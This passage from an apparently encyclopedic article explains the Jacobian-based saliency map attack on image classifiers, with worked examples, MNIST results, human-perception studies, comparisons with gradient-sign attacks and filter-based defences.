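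It can also accept a harmful pixel because, as Combey and colleagues note, passing the two tests doesn't guarantee that the target's probability will rise. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the second is the target, and brightening a pixel changes their logits at rates of 3, 1 and −5. The target's derivative is 1 and the other two sum to −2, so the pixel passes both tests with a score of 2. But the leading class's logit rises three times as fast as the target's. The derivative of $\log F_t$ is $0.99 \times 1 - (0.98 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 5) = -1.9$, so brightening the pixel makes the target less likely.

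The identity for probabilities also helps to reconcile two findings about whether searching over pairs is worth the extra computation. Combey and colleagues found that pairs worked better than single pixels in their version of the attack, which still uses logit derivatives. Carlini and Wagner found that single pixels did as well as pairs, with a small fraction of the computation. Their version uses probabilities, computed from scaled-down logits so that the derivatives don't vanish, and ranks pixels by $\alpha - \beta$ instead of the product. Since $\beta = -\alpha$, this score equals $2\alpha$, which depends only on the target derivative, so searching over pairs could not have changed the order.

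Some programmers leave out the other classes altogether. In *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, a GitHub question, HIT1180300227 noted that one toolbox ranks features only by their gradient towards the target. The attack still cut the accuracy of this user's intrusion detector from 90% to 20%. A maintainer replied that the missing terms may be negligible in many applications. One user's experience is weak evidence, but it fits the algebra, because with probabilities the missing terms would add no information.

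### A worked example with four pixels

A very small classifier shows the whole procedure. It has four pixels, all at 0.5, and three classes. The logits are linear functions of the pixels and start at (2, 0.5, 0), so the network predicts class 1. The attacker wants class 2. The Jacobian of the logits is the same everywhere because the functions are linear:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
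|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Class 2 (target) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Class 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Classes 1 and 3 together | −2.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Score for brightening it alone | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Pixel 3 fails because brightening it lowers the target class's output. Brightening pixel 4 raises the target's output by 0.5 and the main rival's by 0.2. Pixel 4 fails only because the outputs of all non-target classes, including the rival, rise by a total of 0.1.

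The attack now scores the six pairs:

| Pair | α | β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | −3.3 | 9.9 |
| 1 and 4 | 2.5 | −2.4 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.5 | −0.7 | 1.05 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

Pixels 1 and 2 win. With $\theta = +1$ they would go to 1.5, but the valid range ends at 1, so each rises by 0.5. The new logits are

$$\begin{aligned} Z_1 &= 2 + 0.5 \times (-3 - 1) = 0 \\ Z_2 &= 0.5 + 0.5 \times (2 + 1) = 2 \\ Z_3 &= 0 + 0.5 \times (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35 \end{aligned}$$

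The network now predicts class 2, and the attack stops after one round. The target's probability has gone from 16% to 75%.

Pixel 1 alone would have been enough. Setting only that pixel to 1 gives logits of (0.5, 1.5, 0.25), so class 2 wins. The attack changed twice as many pixels as it needed to, and because it never backtracks, it doesn't remove the extra change. The extra pixel comes entirely from searching in pairs, not from curvature, since the logits are linear and the predictions exact. A search over single pixels would have picked pixel 1, with its score of 5, and stopped there. In a run that changes dozens of pixels, one extra pixel at the end matters much less.

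An attacker who could only darken pixels would fail here. The pair with the highest score on the darkening map is 3 and 4, with $\alpha = -0.5$, $\beta = 0.8$ and a score of 0.4. Setting both to 0 gives logits of (1.65, 0.75, −0.05), so class 1 still has the highest logit. Only pixels 1 and 2 are left, and darkening either would lower the target's logit, so no pair passes the tests. Working in pairs again makes the result worse, because darkening pixel 3 alone would have left the target 0.75 behind class 1, while darkening both pixels leaves it 0.9 behind.

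With probabilities in place of logits, the target's derivatives for the four pixels are about 0.63, 0.25, −0.20 and 0.05. For pixel 1, the derivatives of classes 1 and 3 are −0.86 and 0.23, which sum to −0.63, as the identity requires. Pixel 4 now passes because it helps the target more than it helps class 1. The best pair is still pixels 1 and 2, which have the largest derivatives, with a score of about 0.88 squared, or 0.78.

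## What the attack achieved on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues presented the attack at a security conference in Saarbrücken in March 2016. All their image results come from one classifier of MNIST digits, based on LeNet, a pioneering network for reading handwriting. The classifier has two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across their input. The first layer has 20 grids and the second has 50. A pooling step after each layer shrinks the result, which then passes through a layer of 500 neurons to the ten outputs. The network trained on 60,000 digits and classified 99.41% of the test images correctly.

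### Success rate and number of pixels changed

A first trial used ten digits, one from each class, and set no limit on the number of pixels the attack could change. The attack brightened pixels until the network classified the image as the target digit, and it succeeded for all 90 combinations of a digit and a wrong target. Depending on the combination, it changed between 2 and 108 pixels (13.78% of the image).

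In the main experiment, Papernot and colleagues took 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets. The attack tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine other digits, for 270,000 attempts in total. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels.

| Source images | Success rate | Pixels changed, successes only | Pixels changed, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
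| Training | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
| Validation | 97.19% | 4.01% | 4.41% |
| Test | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
| All | 97.10% | 4.02% | 4.44% |

A successful attack therefore changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The last column is higher because it includes failed attacks, which used up the limit on changed pixels. The rows are almost identical, so the network was about as easy to fool on digits it had trained on as on new ones. The attack took less than a second per image on a machine with a graphics processor.

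Darkening pixels worked less well. Of 9,000 attempts, 64.7% succeeded, and the successes changed 3.62% of the pixels on average. That average leaves out the third of attempts that failed, presumably the ones that needed the most changes, so its lower value doesn't show that darkening needs fewer changes. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler reason is that most of an MNIST image is already black, so the attack has far fewer pixels to change. Removing ink can make an 8 look like a 3, but it can't make a 1 look like an 8. Darkening had succeeded on all 90 combinations in the ten-digit trial, which would be practically impossible if its success rate there had been 64.7%. Either the ten digits were unusually easy or the absence of a limit helped.

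The 97% success rate depends on the network, as later reruns showed. When Combey and colleagues attacked their own LeNet with the same 14.5% limit, 87.34% of attempts on test images succeeded, with an average of 44.6 pixels changed. They attributed the difference to their network's higher accuracy. Against a second, less accurate network, 96.7% of attempts on the first 1,000 test images succeeded.

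The published accuracies fit this explanation only if they contain an error. The original network's reported accuracy is 98.93% on its training images and 99.41% on the test images, although networks normally do better on images they have trained on. As printed, its test accuracy is within a tenth of a point of that of the network that resisted the attack better (99.49%). If the two numbers were swapped, they would almost exactly match those of Combey's second network (99.34% on training images and 98.94% on test images).

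Two other reruns gave similar pixel counts under different conditions. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) attacked a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel. With a limit of 15% of the pixels, the attack succeeded on 68 of 75 digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports an average of 34.8 pixels, or 4.4%, and says this confirms the original figure. But its average counts only the easiest of the nine targets for each image, while the original counts every target the attack reached, so the rerun needed more pixels when compared on the same basis. Neither figure is a minimum, because the search is greedy, and Carlini and Wagner averaged 16 pixels with a different method.

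### Which digits were hard

Papernot and colleagues broke down the 90,000 attempts on test images by source digit and target digit. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. Among the targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The combinations with low success rates also needed the most pixel changes when they succeeded, and the target 1 had both the lowest success rate and the most pixels changed.

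The researchers tracked the class probabilities during the attack to find out why some pairs of original and target digits were harder than others. The hard pairs needed more pixel changes before the network stopped classifying the image as the original digit. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of pixels for every pair. They link this difference to the network's confidence, which is higher for some digits than for others.

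Confidence in the original digit can explain why some digits are hard to start from, but not why 1 is a hard target, because the average for every target used nearly the same source images. A better explanation is that this attack only adds ink. A 1 or a 7 has little ink and leaves plenty of room for new strokes, while an 8 or a 0 already has a lot. Added strokes can make a 1 look more like an 8, but not the reverse. If this is right, the ranking applies to attacks that brighten pixels on white digits, and different combinations should be hard for an attack that darkens pixels. Papernot and colleagues didn't publish a breakdown for darkening.

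### Two measures of vulnerability

Papernot and colleagues proposed two measures that a defender could use to identify which mistakes an attacker can cause most easily. One requires running the attack, and the other is meant to predict its result.

The first is the hardness of a target class $t$ for a source class $s$:

$$H(s,t) = \int_\tau \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the success rate and $\varepsilon$ the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. The integral is the area under a curve that shows how the change grows as the attack succeeds more often. To estimate it, they ran the attack under nine limits, from 0.3% of the pixels (one pair) to 38.3% (300 pixels), with 9,000 attempts at each. The limit numbered $k$ gives one point on the curve, with success rate $\tau_k$ and average change $\varepsilon_k$, and the trapezoidal rule adds up the strips between neighbouring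 points:

$$H \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{8} (\varepsilon_k + \varepsilon_{k+1})(\tau_{k+1} - \tau_k)$$

Suppose that, as the limit rises, the success rate for one combination goes from 0 to 50% to 100%, while the average change goes from 0 to 2% to 4% of the pixels. The strips have areas of 0.5% and 1.5%, so the hardness is 2%. If the attack never got beyond 50%, the second strip would disappear and the hardness would drop to 0.5%, even though the combination would be harder to exploit. The formula therefore ranks combinations sensibly only when the attack eventually succeeds almost every time. At limits as high as 38.3%, it probably does for most digit combinations, but perhaps not for the hardest.

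The hardness values formed much the same pattern as the average pixel counts from the main experiment. Papernot and colleagues consider hardness more accurate because it uses nine limits instead of one. They didn't test whether a defender could learn anything from it that the simpler average doesn't show.

The second measure, the adversarial distance, needs only the map from the attack's first round:

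$$A(x,t) = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[S(x,t)[i] > 0\right]$$

$M$ is the number of pixels, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a pixel with a positive score and 0 otherwise. The adversarial distance is one minus the share of pixels that the attack could usefully change. A value near 1 means that few pixels qualify, so the target is expected to be hard to reach. In the four-pixel example of the previous section, two pixels had positive scores when brightened alone, so the distance is 0.5. Papernot and colleagues counted pairs of pixels instead, to match the attack. Four of the six pairs in the example had positive scores, so the distance would be 0.33.

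They had tried more complicated predictors, including some based on second derivatives, and found this count accurate enough. Their evidence is a grid of distances for all digit combinations, averaged over 1,000 samples, which looks similar to the grid of hardness values, but they give no correlation between the two. They also wanted to predict which individual images were vulnerable so that a defender could pick them out, and averages over classes can't show that the count works for individual images.

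There is reason to doubt it, because the distance depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not on their size or on how far ahead the correct class is. In a linear classifier the Jacobian is the same for every image, so every image would have the same distance to a given target class, however close it was to being classified as that target. Deep networks aren't linear, and their saliency maps differ from image to image, but the formula still omits the correct class's lead.

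Papernot and colleagues then defined the robustness of a whole network as the smallest adversarial distance over a large set of images and targets. They didn't compare two networks to test whether the one with the higher score resisted the attack better. Burkard and Lagesse (2019) compared versions of LeNet in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, but they used the name "adversarial distance" for a different measure. They ran a strong attack on each version and measured the L2 size of the change the attack needed.

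### What people saw

To test whether people still read the altered digits correctly, Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants saw images in sets of three and said whether each one was a digit and, if so, which.

One group of 74 people saw 222 unaltered images, recognised 97.4% as digits and named 95.3% correctly. A second group of 184 people judged 1,707 images in which the attack had fully brightened varying numbers of pixels. When it had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, they recognised 95% of the images as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that, they named 71% correctly. Including a third group of 203, the groups add up to 461 people, but the reported total is 349. Some people probably took part more than once, since the second group's images come to more than nine per person.

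Papernot and colleagues call 14.29% of pixels changed a threshold, but they didn't locate one. Their bar chart sorts the images into five ranges, and the last runs from 14.29% to 100%, so it groups a digit with 15% of its pixels changed with one that is almost entirely changed. The 14.29% boundary is also the most that the attack could change in the main experiment, 112 of 784 pixels. Recognition may fall sharply at that point, or only at much larger changes. Burkard and Lagesse nevertheless adopted 14.2% as the level at which people are likely to misread a digit, although the study's participants got most digits right even above it.

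The third group judged 5,355 images made with steps of different sizes, from −1 to +1. They named 95% of the digits correctly overall, but only about 90% at the two extremes. With steps of up to 0.7 in either direction, they read the digits about as well as unaltered ones. With the full step of +1, which produced the attack's 97.10% success rate, they misread digits about twice as often as in unaltered images.

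Papernot and colleagues conclude that people "cannot perceive the perturbation". Their questions didn't test this, because someone can see white specks all over a 4 and still read it as a 4. *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, by Harding, Rajivan and colleagues, tested both whether people could read the digits and whether they noticed the changes, using images that Papernot and McDaniel had supplied. They showed the most heavily altered images to 300 people, who named 94.2% of the altered digits correctly, compared with 96.8% of the originals. The participants also rated how similar each altered digit was to its original on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings fell steadily, by about one point for every 50 pixels' worth of changed brightness, so they did notice the changes.

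A small pixel count doesn't guarantee readability either. Sharif and colleagues found that people named 97% of their JSMA digits correctly, no worse than the originals. A member of their team then edited the same 75 digits by hand to try to mislead both people and the network with as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels, slightly fewer than the attack did, and people named the original digit only 3% of the time. JSMA images stay readable because of which pixels the attack changes, so limiting the number of pixels is no substitute for testing the images on people.

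The changes are also easy for a computer to detect. Papernot and colleagues noticed that neighbouring pixels always differed more in the altered digits than in clean ones, because isolated white specks make an image less smooth. *When Not to Classify* (2017) tests an even simpler detector, which counts an image's white pixels and flags the image if the count is too high for the digit class that best matches it. On JSMA images with up to 9% of their pixels changed, the detector scored an AUC of 0.946, meaning it ranked a random altered digit as more suspicious than a random clean one about 95% of the time. Such a detector suits white digits on a black background, and Papernot and colleagues warn that their own check may not work on other data.

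### Digits drawn on a black image

To check that the saliency maps pick out meaningful pixels, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each target digit. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits. Using only the network's derivatives, the attack had put white pixels roughly where a person would draw the strokes.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test on their own network with stronger attacks, and none of the resulting digits were recognisable. Their network already classified the black image as a 1 before any change. The derivatives seem to contain some information about the shape of a digit, but a network can classify an image as a 3 even when a person would not see a 3 in it. The recognisable strokes in the original test may partly result from the greedy search, which changes more pixels than necessary. Such strokes are also a risk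 for the attacker, because drawing part of the target digit can change what people read.

### Training on adversarial images

Papernot and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They added 18,000 adversarial images to the MNIST training set, trained a new network, and made 9,000 new attacks on it. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average change rose by 37.5%. The same shifts in the main results would give a success rate of about 90% and about 43 changed pixels. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

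The increase in pixels changed is better evidence than the fall in the success rate. Combey's two undefended networks differed by more than nine percentage points in how often the attack succeeded, so a drop of seven points could come from ordinary variation between networks. Papernot and colleagues trained only one new network and had no comparison network, such as one trained on digits with random specks.

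Combey and colleagues ran a similar test with 20,000 added images and found an effect of similar size. The success rate fell from 87.34% to 77.94%, while the average change rose from 44.6 to 54.5 pixels. Retraining protected less well against an improved version of the attack, which still succeeded 85.08% of the time on the network trained with ordinary JSMA images.

### Larger images and other attacks

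Papernot and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to expect worse results on larger networks, but they tested none. MNIST is a favourable case because its images are small enough to search every pair of pixels, and a greyscale digit remains readable with white specks on it. Combey and colleagues later reached a success rate of 84.9% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner couldn't run the pair search on ImageNet.

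In the 2015 evaluation, Papernot and colleagues also did not run FGSM or any other attack on their network for comparison. They still call their approach "much more powerful" than earlier gradient methods and count the smaller number of altered pixels among their key results. The pixel count favours their attack by design, since FGSM does not try to limit how many pixels it changes. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, also from November 2015, more cautiously describes the two attacks as suited to different kinds of data, depending on which changes are acceptable.

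## How the attack compares with gradient-sign attacks

The JSMA and the gradient-sign attack FGSM both rely on the network being roughly linear near the current image. The JSMA limits how many pixels change, while FGSM limits how much each pixel changes. For a linear function, there is an exact best change under each limit, which is a standard for judging both attacks.

### The best change under each limit

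Suppose an attacker wants the target class $t$ to overtake the class $s$ that the network now predicts. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of $Z_t - Z_s$ with respect to pixel $i$. In the linear approximation, a change $\delta$ raises this difference by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The attacker should therefore brighten pixels with a positive $g_i$ and darken those with a negative $g_i$, by amounts that depend on the limit on $\delta$.

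Under an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$, the best change is the sign rule that Goodfellow and colleagues derived, with a gain of

$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

An L1 limit of $b$ caps the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels at $b$. Each unit of change at pixel $i$ gains $|g_i|$, so the attacker should put all the change into the pixel with the largest $|g_i|$, for a gain of $b \max_i |g_i|$. If that pixel reaches the end of its range, the remaining change goes to the pixel with the next largest $|g_i|$.

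If the attack can change at most $k$ pixels, the size of each change is limited only by the pixel's range, so each chosen pixel should move to the end of that range. Let $r_i$ be how far pixel $i$ can move, which is $1 - x_i$ if $g_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if $g_i$ is negative. The best choice is the $k$ pixels with the largest products $|g_i|\,r_i$, and the gain is the sum of those products.

An L2 limit falls between these cases. Each pixel should move in proportion to its derivative, as long as it has room. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, use an attack that solves the same linear problem for a general size $\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$. For $p$ above 1, the best step is

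$$|\delta_i| = \min\left\{ r_i,\ \left(\frac{|g_i|}{p\mu}\right)^{1/(p-1)} \right\}$$

where the constant $\mu$ sets the overall size of the change. At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1, which gives the proportional rule. At $p = 1.1$ it is 10, so a pixel with twice the derivative of another moves 1,024 times as far, if it has the room. As $p$ grows, the exponent approaches 0 and all pixels move equally, as in the sign rule.

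### How many pixels match one sign step

If all $n$ pixels have derivatives of the same size $m$, the sign rule gains $\epsilon m n$. Changing $k$ pixels over their full range gains $km$. The two are equal when

$$k = \epsilon n$$

On an MNIST digit, a gradient-sign step with $\epsilon = 0.25$ changes all 784 pixels by 0.25, which gives an L1 size of 196. A saliency map attack reaches the same L1 size by changing 196 pixels by the full range of 1, but its L2 size is 14, compared with 7 for the sign step. In general, when the L1 sizes are equal, the sparse change has a larger L2 size by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If the pixels start at mid-grey, each can move by only 0.5, so the sparse attack needs twice as many pixels to reach the same L1 size.

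Sparse attacks work best on networks whose gradients are concentrated on a few pixels. If a tenth of the pixels share half of the total $\sum_i |g_i|$ equally, a sign step of 0.25 gains a quarter of the total, and the sparse attack can match it by changing 39 pixels, half of that tenth.

### Where the JSMA departs from the best choice

A greedy attack that followed the linear rule would rank pixels by $|g_i|\,r_i$, the size of the gradient times the room left to change the pixel. The JSMA's product score falls short of this because it favours pixels that raise the target class and lower its rivals by similar amounts, ignores the room left and counts all rivals equally. The JSMA also either only increases or only decreases pixel values for the whole run.

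The four-pixel classifier from the worked example shows the result. Every pixel starts at 0.5, so all have the same room:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$, target minus class 1 | 5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| Largest linear gain | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| JSMA score for brightening | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Darkening pixel 3 would help five times as much as brightening pixel 4, but a run that only brightens pixels can't make that change. The pair search ranks pixel 4 above pixel 3 as a partner for pixel 1, with a score of 6 against 1.8. If the attack could move each pixel in its better direction, changing pixels 1 and 3 would gain 3.25, while changing pixels 1 and 4 would gain only 2.65.

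When the JSMA uses probabilities instead of logits, it ranks pixels only by the derivative of the target class's probability. A targeted sign attack with the cross-entropy loss uses the same derivatives, apart from a factor common to all pixels. The JSMA selects pixels by the sizes of these derivatives, whereas the sign attack keeps only their signs.

### The same target reached in four ways

In the four-pixel classifier, class 1 leads the target by 1.5. The sum of $|g_i|$ is 8.8, so the sign rule has to move every pixel by $1.5/8.8$, or about 0.171. Pixel 1 alone closes the gap by moving $1.5/5 = 0.3$. The table compares these changes with the shortest one by L2 and with the change the JSMA made:

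| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign rule, all four pixels by 0.171 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Pixel 1 alone by 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All four pixels in proportion to $g$ | 4 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| JSMA, pixels 1 and 2 by 0.5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The single-pixel change is smaller than the sign step by every measure except L-infinity, because pixel 1 accounts for 57% of the total gradient. If the same total were spread evenly across the pixels, the sign step would stay at 0.171, but a single pixel would have to change by 0.68, which would take it outside its allowed range.

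The JSMA's change is the largest in three of the four columns. Its full step closes a gap of 3.5 when only 1.5 is necessary. This doesn't matter to an attacker who cares only about how many pixels change, but the last step is wasteful by any other measure.

### Differences in design

Papernot and colleagues compute the pair score from the whole Jacobian, but the score depends only on the target's row and the sum of the other rows. That sum is the gradient of a single number, the total of the other logits, so two backward passes per round are enough for any number of classes.

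The JSMA takes more computation than FGSM, largely because it works in repeated rounds. A typical successful attack on a digit changes 32 pixels in 16 rounds. That takes 160 backward passes with the full Jacobian or 32 with the shortcut, while FGSM needs one. The JSMA also computes nearly five million scores in its search over pixel pairs. Because FGSM never recomputes its gradient, comparing it with the JSMA doesn't separate the effect of changing fewer pixels from the effect of taking several steps. The basic iterative method, which repeats small sign steps, is a fairer comparison.

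The JSMA always targets a chosen class, while untargeted FGSM tends to end in whichever wrong class is closest. On the four-pixel classifier, untargeted FGSM changes each pixel in the same direction as the targeted version and also ends in class 2. An attacker who wanted class 3 would fail with either method, because no setting of the four pixels is classified as class 3.

Neither attack is always harder to see. On MNIST, a sign step of 0.25 puts a grey haze over the image, and the JSMA adds white specks. On colour photographs, a much smaller sign step is usually enough to fool the network, and people may not notice it. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), which introduces a newer attack that limits how many pixels change, acknowledges that sparse changes remain visible because the size of the change to each pixel is not limited.

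The same paper tests both limits at once, so the attack may change only the pixels inside a small shape, and each by no more than $\epsilon$. The target is an undefended network that correctly classifies 83% of clean photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Shape | Pixels | ε | Pixels × ε | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 208 | 8/255 | 6.5 | 44.2% |
| Circle | 208 | 64/255 | 52 | 8.8% |
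| Letter A | 1,747 | 8/255 | 55 | 2.0% |

When the changed pixels have similar derivatives, the linear gain depends on the number of pixels changed times the step size. The attacks in the last two rows have nearly the same product and do similar damage, even though one changes eight times as many pixels as the other.

A gradient-sign step suits features that vary continuously. A step of 0.1 gives a binary feature, such as whether a word occurs in a document, an invalid value, and rounding to the nearest valid value undoes the step. The JSMA's full step takes a feature from one valid value to the other, so it needs no rounding.

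### Both attacks on the same networks

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran both kinds of attack on the same images, the first 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset. They used the CleverHans versions of FGSM, the basic iterative method and the JSMA. They ran the JSMA with two target classes for each image, the next one in numerical order and the one with the lowest predicted probability.

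The study counts FGSM as successful when the network gives any wrong answer, but the JSMA only when it reaches its target. The share of images that the network got wrong puts them on the same footing:

| Images | Attack | Any wrong answer | Target reached | Seconds per image | Pixels changed | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 46% | – | 0.002 | 56.0% | 5.91 | 0.302 |
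| MNIST | Basic iterative | 91% | – | 0.01 | 51.3% | 4.76 | 0.302 |
| MNIST | JSMA, next class | 73% | 71% | 0.8 | 4.7% | 4.33 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | JSMA, least likely | 60% | 48% | 1.0 | 5.3% | 4.57 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 85% | – | 0.02 | 99.7% | 0.86 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | Basic iterative | 92% | – | 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.37 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, next class | 100% | 100% | 8.4 | 7.9% | 4.95 | 0.896 |
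| CIFAR-10 | JSMA, least likely | 100% | 98% | 13.6 | 9.8% | 5.49 | 0.904 |

On MNIST, the JSMA fooled the network more often than FGSM but less often than the iterative sign attack, which used the same $\epsilon$ as FGSM. Much of the JSMA's advantage over FGSM could therefore come from recomputing the gradient. However, the comparison puts the JSMA at a disadvantage because it had to aim for a specific class, which might be difficult to reach. Each row covers only 100 images, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

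Measured by L2 norm, the JSMA's changes were smaller than FGSM's on MNIST but almost six times as large on CIFAR-10. The rule $k = \epsilon n$ predicts that a sparse attack on MNIST needs to change 237 pixels to match a sign step of 0.302, but the JSMA changed about 37. Concentrated gradients and repeated steps both help the JSMA. Many of FGSM's changes also have no effect because they would darken pixels that are already black, which probably explains why it changed only 56% of the image.

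On CIFAR-10 the prediction is instead too low. An $\epsilon$ of 0.016 should correspond to about 49 of the 3,072 colour values, but the JSMA changed at least 81. It had a harder task and ranks pixels imperfectly. Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks to make the network confident in its wrong answers, so neither comparison measures the fewest pixels or the smallest $\epsilon$ that would have worked.

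The JSMA was hard to tune this way. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence was 40% to 43% on JSMA images and 85% on FGSM images. The JSMA stops as soon as the target class becomes the network's top prediction, whereas FGSM takes its full step even if a shorter one would have been enough.

The saliency map attack was also 400 to 680 times slower than FGSM, and on ImageNet it ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which form 11.3 billion pairs. The attack needs two four-byte numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for each pair, and storing them all takes about 90 gigabytes.

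### Filters that undo one attack but not the other

The purpose of the 2017 study was to test simple filters as a defence. One filter reduces the number of brightness levels, to two on MNIST (pure black and white) and to 16 per colour on CIFAR-10. The other replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and 2 by 2 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the network's accuracy on the attacked images:

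| Images and attack | No filter | Fewer levels | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 54% | 92% | 59% |
| MNIST, basic iterative | 9% | 87% | 14% |
| MNIST, JSMA, next class | 27% | 50% | 82% |
| MNIST, JSMA, least likely | 40% | 49% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 15% | 21% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10, basic iterative | 8% | 29% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA, next class | 0% | 23% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA, least likely | 0% | 20% | 76% |

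On MNIST, rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 undoes a gradient-sign step that raises a black pixel to 0.3, but a pixel that the JSMA has turned fully white stays white. A median filter works better against the JSMA because it removes an isolated speck when most pixels in the window are unchanged. It can't recover the original brightness when a gradient-sign step has changed all of them.

Rounding pixel values did little against FGSM or the iterative method on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that these two attacks change the images too much for their filters, which worked far better against stronger attacks that make smaller changes. The median filter also lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

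These attackers didn't know about the filters. A sparse attacker who did could place the changed pixels next to one another, where a median filter is less likely to remove them. *Sparse-PGD* reports that changing two patches of 3 by 3 pixels cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.9% to 1.7%.

### Detecting dense and sparse changes

The filters can also detect attacks. If the network's output changes a lot when an image passes through a filter, the image is suspicious. With thresholds chosen to give about 5% false alarms, Xu and colleagues caught 84% to 89% of successful JSMA images on CIFAR-10, but only 21% of FGSM images and 55% of those from the iterative method. On MNIST they caught at least 98% of each.

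*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detects both kinds of change with a test that doesn't depend on the attack. The test compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the outputs of the classifier's second-to-last layer. One statistic measures whether these outputs are more or less spread out than usual. Another measures how they change when random noise is added to each image. The test combines the two statistics and flags the whole batch if the difference from the reference set is larger than chance would explain, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

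For dense attacks on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of 50 images once $\epsilon$ reached 4/255. At the smallest step, 1/255, it flagged 22% of batches from the basic iterative method and 81% from FGSM. Detection was more reliable for Sparse-PGD, which fully alters a small number of pixels, than for these 1/255 changes to every pixel, with a rate at or near 100% for budgets of 10 to 100 pixels.

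How well each statistic worked depended on the attack. Under the smallest L1 limit in the study, the spread statistic flagged 97.7% of batches and the noise statistic only 23.1%. Against a dense attack designed to evade the detector, the spread statistic flagged only 18.6% of batches of ten, while the combined test still caught 81.8%. The sparse attacks tested weren't designed to evade detection.

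A batch test can't identify which image is adversarial, and it is less likely to detect an attack when most of the batch is clean. When a dense attack of 4/255 altered one image in five, the combined test flagged only 35% of 50-image batches. An attacker who needs only one success could therefore go undetected among ordinary traffic.

### Attacks between the two extremes

Duhme and colleagues measured how the choice of limit affects attacks on real networks. They attacked nine networks on four image collections, with $p$ between 1 and 2. For each combination, they adjusted the attack's size until accuracy fell to a third of its normal value, so the attacks they compared did equal damage.

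One of their two sparsity scores, the Hoyer measure, compares the L1 and L2 sizes of a change to $n$ pixels:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \|\delta\|_1 / \|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The score is 0 if all pixels change equally and 1 if only one changes. In the four-pixel classifier, the sign step scores 0, the single-pixel change scores 1, and the proportional change scores 0.43.

Under the linear rule, changes should become steadily sparser as $p$ falls to 1, but on real networks average sparsity peaked at about $p = 1.3$. Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to their software, since they used one attack at $p = 1$ and another for larger $p$. Their paper is inconsistent about which of the two gave sparser changes in this comparison. On most networks, the attack used at $p = 1$ changed more pixels than the other attack did at $p = 1.01$.

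Repeated steps are another reason the linear prediction fails. Each step may concentrate on a few pixels, but the gradient then changes and the next step can change others. Near $p = 1$, attacks on vision transformers changed a large share of all the pixels. An attacker who can change only a few features therefore can't rely on an L1 limit and has to limit the number of changed features directly.

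Smoothness, which measures how similar the changes to neighbouring pixels are, rose with $p$ and levelled off at about 1.4. Values of $p$ from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best combination of sparsity and smoothness. This combination helps an attacker who wants changes that are hard to see, but it matters little for data without neighbouring pixels.

### Whether training against one attack protects against the other

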